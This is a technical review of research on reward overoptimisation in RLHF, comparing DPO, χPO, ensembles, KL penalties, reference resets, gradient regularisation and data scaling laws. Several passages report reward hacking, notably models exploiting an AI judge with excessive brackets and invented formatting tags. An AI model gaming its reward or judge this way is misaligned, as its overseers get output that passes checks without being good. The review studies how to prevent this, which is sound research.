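Actual reward models may not have this problem. The researchers scored 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha, and the scores looked roughly normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with extreme rewards. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would raise the average reward by only about 0.02, while adding 13 nats of KL divergence. These tests used models from 2023 and measured the rewards, not the errors in them. Even with a heavy tail, reinforcement learning might never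 find the policies in the proof, and capping the reward rules them out.

### The summarisation experiments

Huang and colleagues tested χPO by training a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on about 93,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. They used GPT-4o to compare the model's summaries with the dataset's example summaries for 512 posts. The win rates are averages over three runs, with standard errors.

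| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% ± 1.3 | 55.8% ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% ± 0.6 | 50.3% ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% ± 1.6 | 38.0% ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% ± 1.6 | 14.7% ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% ± 2.3 | 3.4% ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% ± 0.8 | 0.5% ± 0.2 |

χPO was much less sensitive to a small β or long training, but its best result was no better than DPO's within the margin of error. The comparison at equal β also favours χPO, which penalises movement more heavily and stayed closer to the reference model. A developer who chose β well and stopped DPO after one pass would have done about as well.

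The experiments also used a different loss from the one in the main theorem. To make training more stable, the researchers chose φ for each β from several versions they tried. In five of the six settings, they replaced z with z^(1/4), and in four of those they also cut the weight on log z to 0.1. With both changes, a reward of 5β multiplies a response's probability by about 380, which is more than under KL divergence. The limit is stricter than KL divergence only at higher rewards. At 20β, for example, the factor is about 125,000 instead of 485 million. The researchers expect a similar guarantee for this version, but one that improves more slowly as data are added, and they did not write out the proof.

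### Adding an SFT term to DPO

A rival remedy keeps the logarithm and adds imitation of the chosen response:

DPO loss − w log π(y⁺|x),

where w sets the strength of the second term. This directly counters the DPO weakness described earlier, in which probability can drain from both responses in a pair to something nobody has compared. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, point out that β changes only the size of each pair's push on the model, while the SFT term changes its direction.

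They derive the loss from pessimism, using an adversary that picks a reward function to make the policy look as bad as possible but is penalised for fitting the preference pairs poorly. The adversary can therefore assign low rewards with little penalty only where there are few pairs. The policy that does best against this adversary has a shortfall that shrinks with 1/√N and depends on coverage of only the comparison policy.

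Liu and colleagues have to swap the order in which the policy and the adversary's reward function are chosen to get the simple loss above. The swap is valid if the set of possible reward functions is convex or nearly so, which roughly means that a blend of two functions in the set is also in the set. Huang and colleagues object that neural networks of a fixed size don't satisfy this condition. In an extended version of their four-answer example, the two reward functions lead to two candidate policies that fit the SFT term equally well, because neither rare answer is in the data. The term therefore doesn't favour either policy, and DPO with SFT fails like plain DPO.

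The objection disproves the general guarantee, but it depends on there being only two candidate policies. If the policy could assign any probabilities to the answers, the SFT term would raise the probability of the plain answer. Real networks fall somewhere between these two cases.

In tests with two 7-billion-parameter models, GPT-4 judged the version with the SFT term better than plain DPO 56% and 54% of the time. With about 150 prompts per test, neither figure is clearly different from 50%. The SFT term did keep the chosen responses more probable during training, as intended.

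### When other models wrote the responses

χPO's guarantee assumes that the reference model wrote the pairs, while developers often reuse responses from other models. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, prove that χPO can fail in that case. Their example has a good response that appears often and a bad one that appears once. If the bad one happens to win its only comparison, DPO, IPO and χPO (with β up to 1/3) can all shift too much probability to it. The failure has a probability of at least about 10%, however many pairs there are, and costs more than 0.15 on a reward scale from 0 to 1. In a second example, a good response loses by chance and training damages a model that was already the best available. The SFT term does not prevent this second failure.

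They then compared the methods on Llama-3-8B models. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent.

| Prompts and source of responses | Before | DPO | DPO with SFT | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, other models | 8.0 | 18.5 | 18.3 | 11.1 |
| UltraFeedback, other models | 4.8 | 22.5 | 19.1 | 13.2 |
| HelpSteer2, the model itself | 33.4 | 40.9 | 39.9 | 42.1 |
| UltraFeedback, the model itself | 33.4 | 44.2 | 46.0 | 44.3 |

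χPO did about as well as DPO on the model's own responses and much worse on responses from other models. This fits the theory, since a chi-squared penalty strongly resists large changes in probability, even towards good responses that the data cover well but the reference model rarely writes. However, the tests with other models' responses also started from weaker models, which had more to learn and so more to lose from a strict penalty.

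Rashidinejad and Tian's method, POWER-DL, scored 4.5 to 13 points above DPO in these tests. It includes an SFT term and gradually moves the labels of rarely compared responses towards the model's predictions, so that a single unrepresentative label stops changing the policy.

### Ensembles and excessive pessimism

Another way to detect thin data is to train several models and see where they disagree. A developer can use an ensemble of reward models and score each response by the lowest reward any of them gives it. Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that such ensembles reduce reward exploitation but do not eliminate it. An ensemble can't detect an error that all its members share, such as a preference for long answers learned from the same biased labels.

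*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to DPO. Its method, PEPO, splits the pairs into separate subsets and trains a policy on each with a slightly modified DPO loss. The final probability of a response is proportional to the lowest probability any policy gives it, after a correction for each policy and prompt. If three policies give one response probabilities of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.02, and another 0.20, 0.18 and 0.15, the second response is 7.5 times as likely as the first, ignoring the correction.

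To generate text this way, PEPO draws a response from one policy and accepts it with a probability that depends on how much lower the ensemble's minimum is. It therefore needs more attempts on prompts where the policies disagree.

PEPO has a single-policy guarantee that does not require knowing which models wrote the pairs. This matters for datasets such as UltraFeedback, which includes GPT-4 responses whose probabilities developers can't look up. The proof covers only finite lists of prompts and responses, with a policy that can set each probability separately. In experiments, PEPO improved on DPO for models with 7 to 34 billion parameters.

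Pessimistic methods can also be too cautious. Suppose one response has a known reward of 1, and another has a reward somewhere between 0.9 and 3. A method that maximises the worst-case reward picks the first, giving up a possible gain of 2 to avoid a possible loss of 0.1. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, instead minimise the worst-case regret, which is the gap between the chosen policy and the best policy under the same reward function. This rule would favour the second response.

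In the experiments, training to maximise the worst-case reward reached a peak gold reward of 0.79, below ordinary PPO (1.20) and GRPO (1.27), while training to minimise the worst-case regret reached 1.43. Maximising the worst-case reward lost more from excessive caution than it gained from avoiding the reward model's errors.

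## Whether a penalty toward the reference model is needed

Methods such as χPO strengthen the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Some researchers doubt that training needs a fixed penalty at all, because it restrains good changes as well as bad ones.

### What a fixed penalty costs

A fixed penalty slows learning. After a policy learns a better way to answer, the penalty for differing from the reference model still applies in every later batch, and the policy stops improving once the next gain in reward would be smaller than the added penalty.

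The penalty also preserves the reference model's faults. Under the formula for the optimal policy, two responses with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities from the reference model, for any β. So if the reward wrongly accepts some answers, the ratio of right to wrong answers among those accepted is the same as under the reference model.

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, measured the harm this can do. They trained a transformer with about 100,000 parameters to multiply two digits between 2 and 9, which gives 64 questions. For each question, a checking program accepted the right answer and one wrong answer planted by the researchers. Before reinforcement learning, about 13% of the accepted answers were wrong. A policy that keeps this mix can be right at most about 87% of the time, even if the program accepts every answer the policy gives.

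Without a penalty, the policy was right 97.8% of the time. With β = 0.3, it was right 82.1% of the time, and the mix of accepted answers was the same as at the start. The gap between 82% and 87% arises because, at β = 0.3, acceptance multiplies an answer's odds by only 28, so the policy still gives some answers that the program rejects.

The policy without a penalty could improve on the old mix because each question had a different planted answer. When the policy gave one of these answers to any of the other 63 questions, the program rejected it. All the questions share the network's weights, so the answer became rarer everywhere. When all 64 questions accepted the same wrong answer, the program never rejected it. Accuracy reached only 84% at the learning rate the researchers selected, and at three times that rate the wrong answer's share of accepted answers rose by 60 percentage points.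 A strong penalty would have held that share near 13%. The penalty therefore helps when the reference model's mix is better than the one training would reach without it.

A penalty also does not correct the reward model. A large β can limit the effect of an overrated answer, but the same reward model will still overrate that answer in the next training run.

### What the penalty does for a learned reward

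The main argument for a penalty is that a reward model is most reliable on responses like those it learned from. Wang and colleagues, in their work on worst-case regret, use a standard inequality that makes this precise. If h is the reward model's error on a response, then for any positive number λ,

average h under π ≤ (1/λ) × [ KL(π ‖ π_ref) + log( average of e^(λh) under π_ref ) ].

The second term depends only on the reference model, so the divergence is the only part of the limit that grows during training. Suppose the errors on the reference model's responses are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. With the best λ, the limit is 0.5 × √(2 × KL), which is 1.0 at 2 nats and 2.2 at 10 nats. If the positive errors are heavy-tailed, the second term is infinite and the inequality sets no finite limit, which agrees with the result of Kwa and colleagues.

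### Keeping earlier abilities

Developers also use the penalty to prevent forgetting, the loss of abilities that the model had before training. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, chemistry or tool use and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. SFT improved the new skill but weakened old ones, while reinforcement learning left the old ones almost unchanged. Forgetting increased with the KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task. This divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image-recognition experiment.

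The reinforcement learning runs stayed close to the starting model without a penalty because they learned from the model's own responses. If a task has many good solutions, reinforcement learning strengthens the ones the model already gives, while SFT pulls the model toward whichever solution its examples contain. In the image experiment, any even digit counted as a correct label for a picture of a 4. When the researchers chose the correct labels closest to the network's existing behaviour, SFT caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

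Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, tested the penalty on Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on general-knowledge questions, SFT gained 11.1 points on that task and lost an average of 38.5 points on others, while GRPO gained 14.6 points and lost nothing. Removing the penalty, by lowering β from 0.05 to 0, made little difference to gains or losses, except when they trained Llama models to follow precise instructions. SFT also caused much less forgetting when the current model generated new training responses at the start of each pass.

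Chen and colleagues explain the difference using a model with two peaks of probability, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. SFT first stretches the new peak towards the target and then takes probability from the old one, whereas reinforcement learning moves the new peak and leaves the old one mostly intact. They also report that divergence and forgetting were not always linked in their experiments, so divergence is an imperfect warning sign.

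Both studies used rewards for verifiably correct answers. A learned reward can keep moving the policy away from the reference model after the policy has learned the task, so RLHF without a penalty may cause more forgetting than these studies found.

### Whether the penalty protects variety

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argued that maximising reward alone inevitably collapses a model's distribution of responses. A KL penalty prevents complete collapse in theory, because every response the reference model can give keeps some probability.

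*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash et al., 2025) shows that the remaining variety can be negligible, because the optimal policy is very sensitive to small differences in reward. If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and β = 0.001, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. If two good answers have equal rewards, the one that is rarer under the reference model stays just as rare relative to the other at any β.

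The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for each. The optimal policy would have kept the model's original ratio between the two. Yet all but one of the runs with an ordinary penalty ended up giving a single number, usually 1, which had been more likely at the start. Training therefore lost more variety than its objective required. Li and colleagues describe a mechanism that could explain this, in which the more common of two equally rewarded responses gets more reinforcement, so its lead grows.

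GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy changes the reward. They take the most probable good response in a batch, z, and give every other good response y the reward

r(z) + β log[ π_ref(z) / π_ref(y) ].

The second term exactly offsets y's rarity under the reference model, so the optimal policy gives all good responses equally often. If the reference model gave z a probability of 40% and y 5%, the bonus for y would be β log 8. With this change, many runs on the number task gave 1 and 2 about equally often. On open-ended questions with a learned reward, the better of two versions gave 4.62 distinct kinds of answer on average, against 3.96 for GRPO and 4.01 before training. The method did not improve on GRPO on a separate measure of differences in meaning.

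Other papers find the penalty more useful. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reports that variety keeps falling without a penalty, and that adding one preserves some variety if the starting model is capable, but lowers training accuracy. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports that the usual penalty left a model with one style of solution, while the reversed divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), preserved several. GX-Chen and colleagues find that the direction of the divergence matters less than β and the sizes of the rewards.

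*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to the objective of maximising average reward. It divides each reward by the outcome's probability, which removes the pressure to collapse, so the penalty only has to keep the policy near the reference model.

These results are compatible if a penalty slows the loss of the reference model's variety but cannot add to that variety. When rewards differ, a weak penalty does little even to slow the loss.

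### Resetting the reference model

A reset replaces the frozen reference model with a copy of the current policy. Training continues with the same β, so the penalty limits how far the policy moves between resets rather than over the whole run.

In theory, this is the same as using a weaker penalty. Each round multiplies a response's probability by e^(r/β), apart from normalisation, so k rounds give

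π_k(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) e^(k r(x,y)/β).

This is the optimal policy for a single round with penalty weight β/k. In the earlier three-response example, one round at β = 1 gives probabilities of 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. A second round gives 0.07, 0.27 and 0.66, the same as a single round at β = 0.5.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues tested the prediction in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model to label the training pairs and judge the results. In the GRPO runs with resets, they reset the reference model every 200 steps. The table gives win rates, in per cent, against the dataset's example summaries.

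| Model | SFT | DPO | DPO with resets | GRPO with a fixed penalty | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 45.9 | 45.5 | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6 | 68.0 | 66.6 | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4 | 48.5 | 49.7 | 54.1 | 70.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1 | 71.6 | 73.4 | 82.5 | 82.0 |

Resetting the reference model raised GRPO's scores by 8 to 16 points for three of the four models. A weaker penalty could not match this. Five rounds at β = 0.3 with resets should have the same optimum as a single round at β = 0.06, and the two did reach similar proxy rewards at about the expected point, but the gold reward was clearly higher with resets. Lowering β in steps while keeping the original reference model also helped, but less than resets did.

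Ackermann and colleagues examine the course of training to explain the result. In each round, the proxy reward rose quickly and levelled off. With further training, the gradient shrank and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's new responses. The next round started where the reward model was more reliable, and the new reference model kept the policy near that region. Longer rounds worked better but required more computation. Resets did little for DPO, possibly because it has no separate reward model whose errors the policy could exploit.

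### Steering toward flat optima

Gradient regularisation aims for such regions directly. Small changes to the policy's weights barely change the average reward at a flat optimum but change it a lot at a sharp one. Ackermann and colleagues argue that sharp peaks are often errors, because true quality rarely jumps when an answer changes slightly, whereas a judge may give a wrong answer a high score for odd formatting.

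If J is the average proxy reward, the method maximises

J − γ‖∇J‖²,

where ∇J is the gradient with respect to the policy's weights and γ sets the strength of the penalty. To estimate the effect of the second term, the method computes the gradient, shifts the weights slightly along it, and computes the gradient again. In one experiment this raised the time for a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which hardly matters when generating the responses takes 7.4 seconds.

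The researchers also prove a link between sharpness and reward error. Suppose two similar responses differ in true reward by at most 0.1, but the reward model scores them more than 2 points apart. If a fraction p of the sampled pairs are like this, the reward model's loss exceeds the true reward function's by at least 2p(σ(2) − σ(0.1))², or about 0.25p. The full argument treats responses as points in a continuous space, but text is discrete, so the evidence for language models is experimental.

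In those experiments, Qwen 2.5 models learned from GPT-4.1 Nano's preferences to follow general instructions, and GPT-4.1 Nano also judged the results. The 3-billion-parameter model's win rate against reference answers was 44.2% with no regularisation, 52.8% with a KL penalty and 59.2% with gradient regularisation. The researchers repeated the whole process three times for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and the resulting reward models differed in accuracy.

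| Method | Weaker reward model, first run | Weaker reward model, second run | Strongest reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | 25.1% | 27.6% | 38.5% |
| Resets with a KL penalty | 22.3% | 27.1% | 42.4% |
| Gradient regularisation | 28.3% | 29.2% | 40.2% |

Ackermann and colleagues conclude that gradient regularisation is especially useful with weak reward models. Their comparison with resets supports this, but the one with the KL penalty barely does, because gradient regularisation's advantage was 3.2 and 1.6 points with the weaker reward models and 1.7 points with the strongest. The KL penalty may also have been at a disadvantage because Ackermann and colleagues put it in the loss. Shah and colleagues got better models by putting it in the reward, although their tasks had checkable answers.

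Gradient regularisation also offers no clear protection against broad errors. If a reward model scores responses slightly higher for every extra sentence, its error has no sharp peak to avoid. Ackermann and colleagues warn that the method could even favour a flat but wrong optimum, though they did not observe this.

### Correcting the reward

Wang and colleagues' regret method changes the reward signal and adds no KL penalty to the objective. It assumes that the true rewards for a prompt differ from the proxy rewards by at most δ in total, and looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret.

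If the three responses have proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and δ = 2, a policy that always gives the third response could have a regret of 1, because the second response might really be worth 3. Giving the third response 75% of the time and the second 25% achieves the lowest possible worst-case regret, 0.75. With the true rewards from the earlier example (0, 1 and 0.5), this policy scores 0.63, slightly more than the best KL-penalised policy. With δ = 1, the method would always give the third response and score 0.50, so a developer still has to estimate the size of the error.

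A real prompt has too many possible responses to list, so the training algorithm samples a group of them and adds a bonus to each reward. The bonus tends to favour responses with high proxy rewards that the policy does not yet produce often enough. The allowance δ grows with the policy's measured KL divergence from the initial model, since the reward model is probably less accurate further from that model. Divergence therefore affects how much the method relies on the proxy, but does not directly restrain the policy.

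The experiments used a policy with 0.5 billion parameters and averaged five runs. The regret method reached a higher peak gold reward than GRPO, at a KL divergence of about 32 nats. The proxy overstated the improvement by 1.10 at the regret method's peak and by 1.53 at GRPO's. Gold reward could still fall after the peak, so the correction did not remove the need to stop training in time. Both methods were trained without an explicit KL penalty, so the experiments do not show whether the correction beats a well-tuned KL penalty.

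Developers can also repair the reward's mistakes one by one, but it matters which mistakes they repair. Li and colleagues compared two repairs to their checking program that removed the same number of wrong acceptances. Accuracy after training was 8 points higher when they removed the wrong answer that the program accepted for every question than when they removed wrong answers that it accepted for only one question each. At a higher learning rate, the difference was 38 points.

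### What laboratories do

Laboratories differ on whether to use the penalty, even for tasks where a rule checks the answers. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the developers of two open models from 2025, GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3, dropped it for these tasks so that the models could move further from their starting points. Moonshot kept it for Kimi K2 to make training more stable.

Some well-known recipes kept a reference model when learning from preferences. OpenAI trained InstructGPT with a KL penalty and also continued to train the policy on pre-training text, to prevent drops in standard benchmark scores. Olmo 3 learned from preference pairs with DPO, which has the reference model in its loss, before the reinforcement learning stage. Neither recipe shows what laboratories now do when they run reinforcement learning against a learned reward model, and dropping the penalty for rule-checked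 tasks is no evidence that it is safe to drop with a learned reward model.

Ackermann and colleagues' mathematics experiments show why the two cases can differ. They trained Qwen 2.5 models on school problems, scoring correctness with either a rule or a 1.5-billion-parameter AI judge that could see the right answer. The table gives accuracy on test problems.

| Training | Rule, 0.5B model | Rule, 1.5B model | Judge, 0.5B model | Judge, 1.5B model |
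|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

With the rule, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's score by 8 points and made almost no difference to the larger one. With the judge, the larger model trained without a penalty became far worse than before training. The researchers saw models trained without regularisation exploit the judge by using excessive brackets and invented formatting tags. They did not tune the KL penalty for these experiments, so a better β might have narrowed the gap between it and gradient regularisation.

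A rule that compares the final answer with the correct one works equally well however unusual the response is. A judge or reward model can become less reliable as responses become more unusual, and a penalty toward the reference model slows that drift in the responses. With a reward model trained on preferences, many prompts also have no single correct answer to check against.

Rules can fail too, as Li and colleagues' checking program did. They recommend looking for wrong answers that the rule accepts and the model already gives on many prompts, since training is most likely to amplify those errors.

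## How large a budget a dataset can support

A reward model fitted to 300,000 comparisons should make fewer mistakes than one fitted to 3,000, so a developer with more data can let the policy move further. Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how their curves depend on the amount of data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, released in September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias propose one. With M comparisons and a divergence budget of K nats, they find that the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

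√( min{ log M, K } ).

If K is much smaller than log M, the budget limits the policy and extra comparisons add little. If K is much larger, the data are the limit and moving the policy further gains nothing.

### The model behind the law

Suppose each response in a large pool has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p, so p represents how much comparisons made for one prompt help with another. The developer picks M pairs without knowing any rewards, and annotators label them, either perfectly or with Bradley-Terry noise.

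The base policy, which plays the part of the reference model, chooses among the relevant responses without any information about their rewards. Its average reward is therefore μ. The trained policy also sees the labels, but its average divergence from the base policy can be at most K. Its gain is its average true reward minus μ, and Aouad and colleagues prove that

gain ≤ σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ).

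This combines two separate limits, one from the budget and one from the number of responses compared.

### The limit from the budget

The optimal RLHF policy maximises average reward minus b × KL, where b is the price per nat. Putting its formula back into the objective shows that the maximum is b log Z, where Z is the average of e^(reward/b) under the reference model. No policy can do better, so for any positive number b,

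gain ≤ bK + b log( average of e^((R − μ)/b) under the base policy ),

where R is the true reward of the chosen response and the averages run over rewards, labels and prompts.

The base policy ignores rewards, so under it R − μ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. For such a variable the average of the exponential is e^(σ²/(2b²)), which gives

gain ≤ bK + σ²/(2b).

This holds for every b, so we can pick the one that minimises the right-hand side, b = σ/√(2K). Each term then equals σ√(K/2), and the limit is σ√(2K).

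### The limit from the comparisons

1. M pairs contain at most 2M different responses.
2. The labels carry no information about any other response, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average.
3. The gain therefore can't exceed the average of G, where G is the largest value of R − μ among the compared responses that are relevant to the prompt, or zero if none is positive.
4. Since G is either zero or one of these values, e^(G/b) is at most 1 plus the sum of e^((R − μ)/b) over those responses. There are at most 2pM of them on average, so the average of e^(G/b) is at most (1 + 2pM) e^(σ²/(2b²)).
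5. The exponential of an average never exceeds the average of the exponential. Taking logarithms, the average of G is at most b log(1 + 2pM) + σ²/(2b).

The last expression is the one from the budget, with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, so the best b gives σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). Neither argument requires accurate labels, so both limits also hold for noisy labels.

Aouad and colleagues show that a policy can come close to these limits. They compare every pair among about √(2M) responses, which ranks them all with at most M comparisons. The policy draws about e^K of the relevant responses at random and picks the best. As M and K grow, its gain approaches σ√(2 min{K, log(p√(2M))}). Because log √M is half of log M, the guaranteed gain is within a factor of about √2 of the upper limit for large datasets.

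### What ten times as many comparisons buy

If K is not the limiting factor, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons multiplies the predicted gain by √(log 100,000 / log 10,000) = √(5/4), an increase of about 12%. The next tenfold increase adds about 10%. Doubling the gain predicted for 10,000 comparisons would take 10^16 comparisons.

The table gives the exact limits for p = 1. The second column is the budget the all-pairs ranking can use, and the third is the budget beyond which no method can gain more.

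| Comparisons | Usable budget (nats) | Largest useful budget (nats) | Upper limit on gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.8 | 7.6 | 3.9σ |
| 10,000 | 5.0 | 9.9 | 4.5σ |
| 100,000 | 6.1 | 12.2 | 4.9σ |
| 1,000,000 | 7.3 | 14.5 | 5.4σ |

Ten times as much data justifies raising the budget by at most about 2.3 nats. The returns are better when little carries over between prompts. With p = 0.01, for example, the upper limit rises by 20% between 10,000 and 100,000 comparisons. But nobody knows p for a real dataset, so the law is more useful for deciding how the budget should grow with the data than for setting the initial budget.

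### The experiments

The researchers used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to generate 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, then split each prompt's responses into 300 pairs. A 70-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold model and labelled the pairs. The researchers then trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons.

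The researchers then used each proxy to score 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. They selected responses by best-of-n, and also reweighted them by e^(r/β), which approximates the optimal RLHF policy without training a policy. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward at any level of optimisation, and they fitted curves to these peaks. In the noisy runs, they drew labels from the Bradley-Terry model, which changed 33.6% of the labels.

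The table gives R², the share of the variation in peak gold reward that each curve explains.

| Proxy | Labels | Method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Accurate | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B | Accurate | Reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

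The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M but barely distinguish √log M from log M. For the smallest proxy, the two fitted about equally well in all four settings. For the larger proxies, √log M fitted significantly better with accurate labels, but with noisy labels and reweighting the difference was not significant for the 1.7-billion-parameter proxy.

This is unsurprising, because √log M and log M have nearly the same shape over this range. If the two curves agree at 600 and at 300,000 comparisons, they differ halfway between (on a logarithmic scale) by only 4% of the total rise. The choice matters more for extrapolation. For another thousandfold increase in data, the predicted further rise is 85% as large as the one observed under √log M and 111% as large under log M.

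Datasets with more comparisons also had more prompts and gave the proxy more weight updates. Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset, with 600 comparisons, covered two prompts, and the largest, with 300,000, covered a thousand. Each update used 600 comparisons, so the proxy received one update on the smallest dataset and 500 on the largest. Part of the curve may therefore reflect more varied prompts or longer training.

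### What the law leaves out

The model in the proof does not explain why the experiments worked. In that model the pairs share no responses, so the labels show only which response in each pair is better. The winner's expected reward is 0.56σ above the mean, and the labels give no reason to prefer one winner over another, so the expected gain cannot exceed 0.56σ however many pairs the developer buys. Peak reward kept rising in the experiments because a real reward model learns what good responses have in common, which is impossible when rewards are independent, as the proof assumes. The law is therefore best treated as an empirical regularity that the theory only suggests.

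The theorem also describes only the best achievable gain, and doesn't show that true reward falls beyond the right budget. In the construction that nearly reaches the limit, the proxy reward of each response is its expected true reward given the labels. Optimising such a proxy harder can't lower true reward on average, so the gain levels off. The warning against exceeding log M is therefore based on experiments with imperfect reward models, such as Gao and colleagues'.

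The fits describe the peak's height, not the divergence at which it occurred, so they don't directly test the advice about K. Best-of-8,192 also has a divergence of only 8 nats, well below log 300,000 (12.6). The advice also assumes that a policy's divergence goes toward increasing reward. In reinforcement learning, much of the divergence comes from changes that aren't needed to increase reward, so a developer who set a controller's target to log M would probably stop too early.

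Aouad and colleagues list human labels, policy training and pairs chosen during training as open questions. Human labels may matter most, because increasing M would not remove a bias that annotators share.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, analyse the fall with a related model. A highly capable agent optimises a proxy without restraint, and they calculate how much information the proxy must carry about the true reward to keep the average result above a safety threshold. In the simplest case, each outcome is safe with probability g, and the agent can bring it about with probability a. To achieve a safe outcome with probability v, where v is greater than g, the proxy needs at least

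(1/a) × ( v log[v/g] + (1 − v) log[(1 − v)/(1 − g)] )

nats of information. If 1% of outcomes are safe, one in a million is attainable and v is one half, that is 1.6 million nats, or 2.3 million bits. A label on one pair carries at most one bit, so the proxy would need at least 2.3 million labels.

They also prove a result they call Goldilocks' law. However little information the designer supplies, optimising some proxy weakly enough beats the best policy that uses no information, provided that some of the best uninformed policies are really better than others. This supports having a budget but gives no way to find it, and it doesn't guarantee that a developer's existing proxy is suitable. They again assume that rewards are independent across outcomes. In an extension where rewards are the same within known groups of outcomes, less information tends to be required, because an agent can reach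 a group more easily than a particular member of it.

### Dividing effort between prompts, samples and labels

Labels are not the only thing a developer pays for. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the difference between the objective that a developer measures and the true one. Suppose the developer uses u prompts with s sampled responses each, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. With 95% confidence, the difference is at most the sum of three terms:

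- sampling error: (1 + 2βτ) × ( √(2.19/u) + √(2.19/(us)) )
- reward error: √(C × L)
- clipping error: β × the average amount by which |log(π/π_ref)| exceeds τ.

Here L is the reward model's mean squared error on the kind of data it was trained on, and C is the coverage coefficient, extended to include differences in prompts as well as responses. Developers commonly stabilise training by cutting off each sampled log-ratio at the thresholds τ and −τ.

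For a fixed total number of responses, the first term is smaller with more prompts and fewer responses per prompt. Leaving aside the multiplier, 10,000 prompts with one response each give a sampling error of 0.030, while 2,500 prompts with four responses each give 0.044. Several responses per prompt make sense if reading a prompt takes more compute than generating a response. The best number per prompt is then the ratio of reading compute to generation compute, raised to the power 2/3. If reading a prompt takes eight times as much compute as generating a response, each prompt should get four responses.

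Searching for the right stopping point also increases the sampling error. If a developer uses the same 10,000 prompts to pick the best of 100 checkpoints, the error rises from 0.030 to 0.044.

Clipping makes the estimate less noisy but changes what it measures. If 5% of responses have a log-ratio of 30 and τ is 10, clipping removes one nat from the measured divergence, and more sampling does not restore it. The clipped penalty is also the same for a response that has become e^30 times as probable as for one that has become e^10 times as probable, so it is weakest where the reward model has the least training data.

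Tang and colleagues derive the best threshold τ by balancing the sampling error against the clipping error. Let α be the sum of the two square roots in the sampling error. Raising τ increases the sampling error at a rate of 2βα and reduces the clipping error at a rate of β times the share of samples clipped. These rates are equal at the best τ, which therefore clips a share 2α of the samples. That share is about 6% with 10,000 prompts and one response each, and 0.6% with a million prompts.

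The bound gives no rule for how many labels to buy, but it shows when labels matter more than computation. If the reward model's root-mean-square error is 0.1 and C is 9, the reward error is 0.30, ten times the sampling error in the example. Generating more responses does not reduce this error. The developer needs either more labels, which lower L, or labels on responses closer to the policy's own, which lower C.

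### New labels during training

The joint law assumes that the developer chooses every pair in advance. Choosing pairs as the labels arrive helps even in the same model. With accurate labels, the developer can compare each winner with a new response, so 10,000 comparisons find the best of 10,001 responses instead of the best of 141. When every response is relevant, the expected gain rises from about 2.6σ to 3.9σ. The gain still can't exceed 4.5σ, because 10,000 pairs contain at most 20,000 responses.

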